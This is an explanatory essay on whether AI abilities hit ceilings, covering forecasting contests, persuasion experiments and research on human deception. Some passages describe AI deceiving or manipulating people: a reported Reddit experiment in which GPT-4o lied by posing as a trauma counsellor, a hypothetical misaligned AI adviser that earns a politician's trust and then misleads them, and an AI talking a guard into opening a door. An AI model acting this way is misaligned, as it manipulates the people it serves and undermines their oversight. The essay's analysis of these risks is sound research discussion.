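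Chollet thought that returns diminish much more steeply, because science has progressed steadily while the effort put into it has grown enormously. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, similarly holds that the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn more. Part of this difficulty may apply only to people. As Yudkowsky pointed out, each new scientist has to start from nothing and train for longer as knowledge grows, whereas a machine's knowledge can be copied. But discoveries themselves may also get harder to make, and copying wouldn't help with that.

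### A prediction that AI would stop at the human level

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

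Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and they attribute machines' superiority at chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most work. But they argue that forecasting has little room for improvement, because much of the error is "irreducible" (events are partly random) and people have already removed nearly all the rest. If so, trained forecasters' Brier scores are already close to the minimum expected score, p(1 − p). Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. This uncertainty makes their prediction harder to refute, since a small AI lead could come from correcting those failings.

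In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The best forecaster in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, so the human record depends partly on how many people have tried, which has nothing to do with how predictable the world is. Methods have also improved. The reply suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have placed the limit at professional pundits in 1980 and at individual "superforecasters", the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, in 2010.

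This history is a good reason to distrust claims that the current record is final. It doesn't show that much room for improvement is left, because each gain could have been smaller than the one before. The AI Futures Project concedes this, calling forecasting a well-chosen example in which the remaining room "may not be very much".

### The forecasting contests of 2026

*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August, with AI systems in five of the top ten places, de Neufville thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

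Places in the Cup go to individual entrants, whereas the prediction was mainly about teams. Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the Cup, has a closer test, in which the ten best bots face a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where 0 is a draw:

| Season | Bots' score |
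|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could easily be 6 points in either direction.

A tie could mean that both teams have already removed nearly all the avoidable error, in which case they would keep tying. It could also mean that the bots are still improving, the professionals aren't, and the bots have just drawn level. The bots made up nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by the summer. That one-point change is far too small to tell apart from chance, so it doesn't show that the bots are reaching a ceiling.

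Contest scores can't show whether forecasting ability has reached a ceiling. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a forecaster's success rate depends on how hard the questions are, so contests can show only who is better than whom. The two teams would still have tied if both had halved their avoidable errors since the spring.

A better clue is whether the two teams disagree. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the bots forecast 60% and the professionals 80%. Both teams have an expected Brier score of 0.22, but the average of their forecasts, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21. Two teams with the same information can both reach the lowest expected score it allows only if they give the same probabilities, so if averaging their forecasts improves the score, at least one team could have done better. Metaculus has the forecasts needed to check this.

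Agreement among forecasters would be weaker evidence of a ceiling, since they can share a mistake. Alexander asked two AI forecasting services for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how the question is read. The forecasts could be similar because all three are near the best possible answer or because all three overlooked the same thing.

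Individual results suggest that the bots, at least, have room to improve. On Wilson's combined leaderboard, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. With 274 bots and only ten professionals taking part, luck alone should have put a bot first, so this result is hard to explain unless the top four professionals were better than the bots.

So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held for teams. But they made it when the bots trailed by nearly 20 points, and a clear bot lead over the next few seasons would refute it. The type of question also matters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on standard questions, but that experts still think it is weaker than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance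 of a stock market crash.

The Forecasting Research Institute is studying such questions with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations. Unlike real events, a saved game can be replayed many times, so researchers can see how often each outcome happens. That frequency gives the true probability, so they could also calculate the best possible Brier score and measure how far people and machines are from it.

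Even if accuracy has a low ceiling, its effects can be very large, because a tiny advantage can be used many times. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, though we are less likely to hear from founders whose AI lost money. Suppose a market prices events at 50% when their true probability is 55%. Someone who knows this improves on the market's Brier score by only 0.0025. But if they staked 10% of their money on each event, it would grow by about 0.5% per bet on average, and about 2,200 bets would turn $35 into $2 million. In practice, prices would move against anyone who bet that much.

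### How much room there was in mathematics

Luck can't make a false theorem true the way it can make a bad forecast look good. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, went unproved for more than 160 years after it was posed in 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

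Mathematicians had therefore fallen well short of what was possible on this problem. Some of the credit belongs to Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is evidence that people working without AI had room to improve, but it doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone. It also doesn't show how much improvement is still possible. The first proof was more than 200 times as long as a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later.

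This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument applies only where chance produces much of the error. Mathematics and Go also let a machine check its own work and try as many times as needed. Abilities without these features may have less room for improvement, but we can't infer a ceiling just because people have been stuck for a long time.

The mathematical results also surprised forecasters. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. A single surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen. But Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and they could correct an error that keeps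 going in the same direction. On this subject, at least, human and AI forecasters have performed equally well, but both have fallen well short of the best possible forecast.

### What very high ability brings people

Some psychologists have argued that intelligence stops mattering above a threshold, often put at an IQ of about 120. If so, even a large increase in intelligence above that point might have little effect.

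The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, had to get past a test ceiling before it could look for a threshold above which more ability makes no difference. The top 1% of 13-year-olds get almost everything right on tests designed for their age, so their scores hardly differ. Stanley gave them the SAT, an exam for university applicants about four years older, which spread out their scores. In a 2008 analysis, Park, Lubinski and Benbow followed 1,586 of these children for more than 25 years and compared those whose highest degree was at the same level (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). At each level, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. The top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135, so a threshold at 120 should have left no such trend.

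*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) compared ordinary people's ability in youth with their later education, work, health and social life, using four long-running studies from the United States and Britain with 48,558 participants in total. Most of the relationships were linear or close to zero. Allowing for a curve explained only another 0.1% of the variance on average, and the paper found no point at which more ability stopped helping. The sample is too small to show much about extremes, since only about 65 people in it should have an IQ above 145, and one or two above 160.

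Both studies measure success partly by outcomes that people compete for. A patent goes to whoever is first with the invention, and a good job goes to the strongest applicant. If everyone became more able, the ranking would stay the same and many of these advantages would disappear. The findings are therefore more relevant to one machine that is ahead of everyone else than to a world where many people have equally capable machines.

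Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) seem to contradict them in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. They compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

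The Swedish study measured how able high earners are, which is a different question from how much able people earn. Suppose that every standard deviation of ability adds €5,000 to a man's pay, without limit, and that one man in a thousand, picked at random, also gets a windfall of €1 million. The millionaires will be of average ability, even though more ability always raises pay. The Swedish result is therefore good evidence that something besides intelligence determines who earns the most, but weak evidence that pay stops rising with intelligence.

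For *Can super smart leaders suffer from too much of a good thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) gave 379 mid-level managers a short intelligence test and asked people who worked with them to rate their leadership. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The managers' average IQ was about 111, so the evidence for the fall comes from a minority of the sample. The ratings also measure how good the managers seemed to others, which may differ from how well they led.

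Simonton had predicted the peak decades earlier, on the theory that people have trouble following a leader who is much more intelligent than they are. Under this theory, the best level is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average. A manager with an IQ of 130 would therefore be past the peak with a team that averaged 100, but short of it with one that averaged 115.

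## Persuasion

In 2024, AI persuasion seemed close to its ceiling. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. They showed a message to most of their 25,982 participants, then asked all of them for their opinions. A message from a model of average size shifted its readers' opinions by 5.8 percentage points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the most advanced models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model probably less than a fortieth of their size.

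The fitted relation was

effect = 5.8 + 1.26 × ln(N / 38)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion adds 2.9 points. Going from 70 billion to 700 billion adds another 2.9, although that step takes ten times as many extra parameters. This is what "sharply diminishing returns" means here. But a logarithm never stops rising, so the formula doesn't imply a ceiling.

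The case for an "imminent ceiling" depends on why larger models were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models more often wrote coherently and argued for the assigned position, and that size made no reliable difference after they controlled for this. The most advanced models already did both every time, so they could not become more persuasive by improving at either. The finding doesn't settle whether they could become more persuasive in other ways.

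### From messages to conversations

There were several. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, about one of 707 political issues. They compared what different changes added to the effect:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
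| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds. The 2024 plateau therefore applied only to single messages and to improving models by making them larger. Projecting persuasiveness from model size would have missed the biggest changes. By the 2025 estimate, a hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.2 points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

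Small models could also catch up with stronger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model, trained to predict persuasiveness, to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised the persuasive effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o.

More persuasive conversations were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims.

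Persuasion may still have a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of everything they tried would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. They also mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, but their experiments could not show where such limits lie.

### AI against expert persuaders

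The strongest evidence that AI out-persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026). The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated the position again. The effects below are relative to a chat unrelated to politics.

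| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had every encouragement. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They came back making 54% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. (The last row compares them with AI in the coaching experiment alone. On the same basis, their deficit before coaching was 6.0 points.)

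Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write replies of about the same length and at about the same speed as the debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

This is more informative than the lead itself because it shows what the lead depended on. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and a coached debater about 280, estimated by multiplying the average reply length by the average number of replies. If a website limited the length and speed of messages, these models would be about as persuasive as champion debaters, who are still formidable.

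Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they carry more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

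The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The 54% increase was a gain of about 1.6 claims, which implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation. They still did as well as the restricted AI, which made 12. The debaters may have been more persuasive per claim, with the AI winning because it made far more of them.

If effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, each equal gain requires multiplying the number of claims by the same factor. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. Adding another 4.2 would take about 114 claims in some 5,900 words, or around 25 minutes of reading. No one has tested whether the relation holds that far. But an AI that persuades by volume is limited by its audience's time, however fast it can generate claims.

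### Whether persuasiveness belongs to the persuader

A chess rating is useful because strong players keep winning. If persuasiveness is a similar trait, some people should consistently change more minds than others. Hackenburg and colleagues found very little such variation within a class of persuaders, such as debaters or laypeople. The standard deviation of individuals' true effects was only about 0.7 points, and among debaters before coaching it was estimated at zero.

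Such small differences are almost impossible to see in anyone's record. Suppose that for reasons unrelated to the persuader, the result of a single conversation varies by 20 points, which is roughly in line with the study's margins of error. After n conversations, the share of the differences between persuaders' averages that reflects real differences in persuasiveness is

0.7² / (0.7² + 20²/n)

The typical debater had 18 conversations, so about 2% of the variation in debaters' results reflects real differences between them and the other 98% is luck. Each debater would need about 800 conversations for real differences to account for half of the variation. A leaderboard of these debaters would have been nearly useless for picking the next winner.

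The classes did differ, from 4.7 points for random laypeople to 9.7 for coached debaters. The tournament winners, who were also laypeople, outdid the random ones by 2.5 points, but talent may explain only part of that gap. If laypeople differ by only 0.7 points, even a perfect tournament that picked the best tenth would raise the average by only about 1.2. The rest would have to come from better pay, prizes and the 13 practice conversations the winners had already had, unless ordinary people differ more than the pooled figure suggests.

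AI models show a similar pattern. In the 2024 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much the persuasive effect varied between individual messages (a standard deviation of 3.4 points), between issues (2.3) and between models of the same size (1.0). When these figures are squared to give variances, the message accounts for 65% of the variation, the issue for 30% and the model for only 5%.

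Larger differences between models appear in conversation, though they depend on the instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared four models on two American issues. Some conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and others used the instruction to rely on information that had worked so well in 2025. The effects, as the percentage of people who came to support the model's position, were:

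| | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

GPT-4.1 dropped from second place to last. This was the only change outside the margin of error, so the order of these models on "persuasiveness" depends on a paragraph of instructions.

AI's lead over people also varied with the audience. In the June 2026 experiments, it was 8.7 points among participants who started out fairly hostile to the position and 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable. This may be partly because someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can move up only ten points. AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

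Persuasiveness depends only partly on the speaker. A figure like "13 points" also reflects how much the speaker had to say, the topic, and how far the audience's views could shift. In these experiments, though, the context mostly changed the size of AI's lead and not who was ahead. AI did better than people on all ten issues and in every kind of audience for which the result was clear (45 of 49). AI can be better at this task even if persuasiveness is not a single quantity.

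### Attitudes and actions

Most persuasion experiments measure what people say they think, but what people do usually matters more for a risk argument. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects from animal welfare to nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

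The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

With so few points, these correlations are very imprecise. The first is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any correlation hard to detect. "Uncorrelated" is therefore too strong a conclusion from these two numbers alone.

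Other results support it better. Giving people information about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An AI can have either effect on a person without the other.

This undermines a single persuasion score. Suppose one system moves attitudes by 12 points and signatures by 16, while another moves attitudes by 6 and signatures by 24. As with coding and vision, which system ranks higher depends on how much weight each measure gets. An organiser who needs 10,000 signatures should use the second. A developer that tested only attitudes, as most researchers have, would rank the systems the wrong way round for that purpose. It might also find that a new model was no more persuasive than the last, even though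 the model had become much better at getting people to act.

AI can still lead on both measures. In the last of the June 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because earlier work had found that this moved people to act. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

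However, the canvassers had to type, while their experience was in talking to people, so the experiment doesn't show who would do better on a doorstep. The stakes were also tiny. At the canvassers' pay of £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and brought in 7 pence.

### How much of the effect lasts

All these effects were measured within minutes. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their first three experiments, and 2,782 people rated the same positions again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. When people in the charity experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

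The decline seems to slow down. In the 2025 study, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months, but about 14% of the AI's effect survived. This comparison is rough because the models and issues were different and the estimate of 1.9 has a wide margin of error (0.4 to 3.3). A small lasting change could still matter in a close election. It would be much less useful to an AI that needed someone to keep helping it for a year, unless the AI could keep talking to them.

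### Persuasion outside experiments

Participants in an experiment have agreed to read what the persuader writes. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to this. Of 3,160 people, some spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

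The experiment provides little evidence about how well the AI argued when it got the chance, since people may not mention economic policy to a chatbot very often. But it is a good test of whether laboratory effects carry over to ordinary use, because it measured both in the same study. Here, most of the effect depended on getting people into the conversation.

Political campaigns have the same difficulty. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group that supported the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text voters. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. If every reply had led to a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, the AI would have changed about 2,100 minds, or 0.2% of the people it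 contacted. Doubling either the AI's persuasiveness or the reply rate would have raised that to 0.4%.

Other campaigns had similar results. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a firm that sells AI texting says 5 to 10% of people respond, but it also reports 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from two and a half million texts, which is about 1%. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the November midterms with a response rate of 1.7%. Of those who responded, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, so a few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot for longer than participants in most experiments.

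In a review published two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion outside experiments and found almost none. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls in key races by about four points. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations reached many real people, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli concludes that experiments test persuasion on "easy mode".

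The reply rates are better evidence for this than the election results. Many things affect an election, and a four-point error in the polls could hide a small effect of AI in either direction. An AI-generated advertisement is also closer to the single messages of 2024 than to a conversation. The influence operations in OpenAI's first report date from 2024 and used the models available then.

One objection is that poor results in deployment don't show that the AI is bad at persuasion, since it never gets to persuade people who don't answer the text. In the NPR report, a Republican strategist says that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. The low reply rates therefore mostly measure how well people write opening lines. An AI that could choose whom to contact, when and with what words might do better, but campaigns have not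 shown that it would.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, treats persuasion as "a loose family of abilities" that includes holding attention, building relationships and deceiving people. This broad definition also includes getting a reply, and Linch puts current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional on it. On the narrow definition, changing the mind of someone who is already reading, current AI is ahead of champions. Tadepalli and the experimenters disagree less than they seem to, because they are measuring different abilities.

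Linch also describes a case in which AI did better in the field than in testing. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Their ratings placed the model at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers from Zurich then secretly let it post on the real forum, where it reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. It also lied, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor, which an experiment with ethical approval would not normally allow. The two percentiles measure different things, and people on that forum have asked for an argument. Still, experiments may miss some of what an AI can do when no one is enforcing the rules.

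A better argument for large effects starts with someone who already listens to the AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician who overrules an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician learns to listen when the AI objects. By the time the AI tries to mislead the politician, it has a record of being right. In this case reply rates don't matter, and the AI may not need 1,900 words of claims to persuade.

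The scenario is invented, but nobody has measured how far a trusted AI adviser could influence an official over several months. Hackenburg and colleagues paired strangers, and they note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. If the adviser's influence comes from having been right, however, it isn't a measure of persuasive skill, and extrapolating from 14-minute chats won't predict it.

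For mass persuasion, cost may matter more than skill or trust. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI agents that can hold thousands of conversations a day. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, quotes an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which cheaper conversation does little to reduce. On these figures, the same budget could persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many. This would be a big advantage in a close race, but it is far from mass mind control.

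### The second half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A prediction about persuasion in general would already have failed, because AI has beaten trained debaters and professional canvassers by clear margins, at least in typed conversation.

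These experiments do not yet refute the claim as worded, because none of them asked people to do anything against their interests. Changing an opinion about a policy requires no sacrifice, signing a petition requires only an email address, and someone who gives 21 pence to a children's charity probably thinks it is money well spent. Participants also had no reason to be wary, whereas a security guard whom an AI is trying to talk into opening a door has instructions to refuse and could be fired for agreeing.

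People who resist for a good reason may respond differently to a flood of factual claims. The petition study gives some reason to expect this, since information was the most effective way to change attitudes but the least effective way to get people to act. AI might find another method that works, or the resistance might reduce its persuasiveness to that of a good human salesperson.

A fairly harmless experiment could begin to settle the matter. Researchers would give each participant £5, warn them that someone will try to talk them into swapping it for £2, and compare how many people an AI and experienced salespeople each persuade. If the AI persuaded many more people, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong even by their own standard. If the AI and the salespeople did equally well, the result would support them, but only for small sums and short conversations with strangers.

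## Deception

An AI that tries to talk a guard into opening a door can also lie to the guard. "Superhuman deception" sounds like one ability that a machine could have more and more of, but the word covers three things:

1. Skill is how well someone creates false beliefs when they try.
2. Readiness is how often they try when they have the chance.
3. Opportunity is how many chances the situation offers, and how easy the audience is to fool.

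Suppose a researcher has two chatbots sell used cars with a hidden fault, and scores each by the share of buyers who leave believing the car is sound. The first chatbot lies to 90% of its buyers, but only 20% of those believe it. The second lies to 20%, and 90% of those believe it. Each admits the fault to the rest of its buyers, so both have a deception score of 18%.

If new training made both chatbots lie to every buyer, the first would score 20% and the second 90%. If every buyer brought a mechanic, both scores would fall to almost zero, although neither chatbot had changed. The original 18% doesn't help predict these changes.

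An argument that deception by AI is dangerous has to assume both skill at deceiving and readiness to do it, because a machine that never tried to deceive would do no harm by lying, and one that lied constantly but badly would soon be caught. Readiness is a proportion and can't go above 100%, so only skill could rise far above the human level.

### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

Psychologists have disputed for nearly a century whether readiness to deceive is a trait. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and reported the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). In one test, they secretly copied the children's answers, then gave the papers back with a key for the children to mark themselves. They could then compare the copies with the marked papers to see who had changed an answer. In another, children had to make pencil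 marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is very hard to do without peeping.

Hartshorne and May tested children's honesty in different situations and found that honesty in one correlated at only about 0.20 with honesty in another, according to *Moral Character* (2025), a chapter in Malle and Robbins's handbook of moral psychology. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.20 means that 60% of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who are honest on the first. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations rather than a single trait.

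In 1963, Roger Burton reanalysed the more reliable of the tests and found a common factor that explained roughly 35 to 43% of their variance. This sounds like a rebuttal, but low correlations are enough to produce such a factor. When k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component explains

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variance. With six tests and a correlation of 0.2, that is 33%, and six completely unrelated tests would give 17%. Burton showed that the children's honesty had something in common across situations, but it was still a poor guide to what a child would do next.

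In a 1968 book, the psychologist Walter Mischel extended the criticism to personality in general. Researchers since Hartshorne and May had assumed that people's rank order on a trait would stay stable across situations, so that the most conscientious person at work would also be among the most conscientious at home. Mischel concluded that they had been looking for consistency in the wrong places.

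### What averaging restores

Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is too unreliable, and too narrow, to measure a broad disposition. Nobody would judge a pupil's mathematics from one question. If single situations correlate at r, the average of k of them correlates with the average of another k at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If cheating in one situation correlates at 0.2 with cheating in another, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.5 between totals from two sets of four situations, 0.8 for sets of sixteen and 0.9 for sets of thirty-six. A child who cheats in more of the first sixteen situations than other children will therefore very probably cheat in more of the next sixteen. On this reasoning, Hartshorne and May's data are compatible with a real trait of honesty.

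However, averaging does much less for the prediction of a single act. The average of k situations correlates with one new situation at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

which is 0.40 for sixteen situations and never exceeds √0.2, or about 0.45, however many a researcher observes. Even a perfect measure of the trait would leave 80% of the variation in the next situation unexplained. A company that runs an AI model in millions of conversations could use such a measure to forecast roughly how many lies the model will tell. A risk argument often concerns one decisive occasion, and there the measure would be a weak guide. It would be weaker still if that occasion resembled the tests less than they resembled one another, as a real chance to seize power probably would.

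What goes into the average also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) distinguishes stability, behaving the same way in similar situations over time, from consistency, behaving the same way in different ones. Someone who cheats at cards every Friday but never on their taxes is stable without being consistent. Epstein's demonstrations mostly averaged behaviour over days, so they were better evidence of stability than of consistency. In a 1982 study of college students' conscientiousness, Mischel and Philip Peake averaged repeated observations of each behaviour. The same behaviour at different times then correlated at 0.65 on average, but different behaviours correlated at only 0.13. Epstein warned that averaging the wrong things loses information and can make a measure less valid.

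Few psychologists now doubt that moral traits exist. *Moral Character* describes a study that repeatedly asked college students over nine days how honest, compassionate and fair they were being. Single reports from the same day correlated at 0.35 to 0.74, and averages from the two halves of the study at 0.66 to 0.97. These correlations are much higher than Hartshorne and May's, but they are based on self-reports, and people can consistently describe themselves as honest even if they aren't. Another study instead had coders classify recorded snippets of everyday speech. It also found sizeable consistency, with correlations above 0.47, but for behaviours such as gratitude and blame, not for lying.

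Even people's general level of honesty depends on small details of the situation. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people roll a die under a cup and are paid more for reporting higher numbers. Only the participant sees the die, so lying takes no skill and carries no risk of discovery, and differences in the reports come only from readiness to lie. Most people who lie stop well short of the maximum. They lie more if they can roll three times but must report the first roll, apparently because seeing a higher number makes it easier to justify reporting it, though online versions of the experiment have had mixed results. When two or more people had to lie together to gain, about a fifth of 2,716 participants lied as much as possible.

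### How much room a liar has

Research on skill at deception usually measures how well people detect lies rather than how well liars deceive. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged, without special aids, whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies.

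People therefore don't need superhuman skill to deceive a stranger. The result also implies a limit on how much a liar could gain by getting better at hiding the signs of lying. If a liar hid them perfectly, the lies would look exactly like the truth, and people would believe them as often as they believe true statements, which is 61% of the time. That is 8 points more often than people believe ordinary lies, and it would lower the judges' accuracy from 54% to 50%.

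But a liar can also gain by being more believable than the average honest person. If people believed 90% of what a certain speaker told them, whether true or false, they would accept 90% of the true statements and reject 10% of the lies. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy would again be (90 + 10) / 2 = 50%, yet 90% of the lies would succeed. Liars can therefore have a lot of room to improve even when judges perform at chance, and a test that reports only the judges' accuracy can't reveal it.

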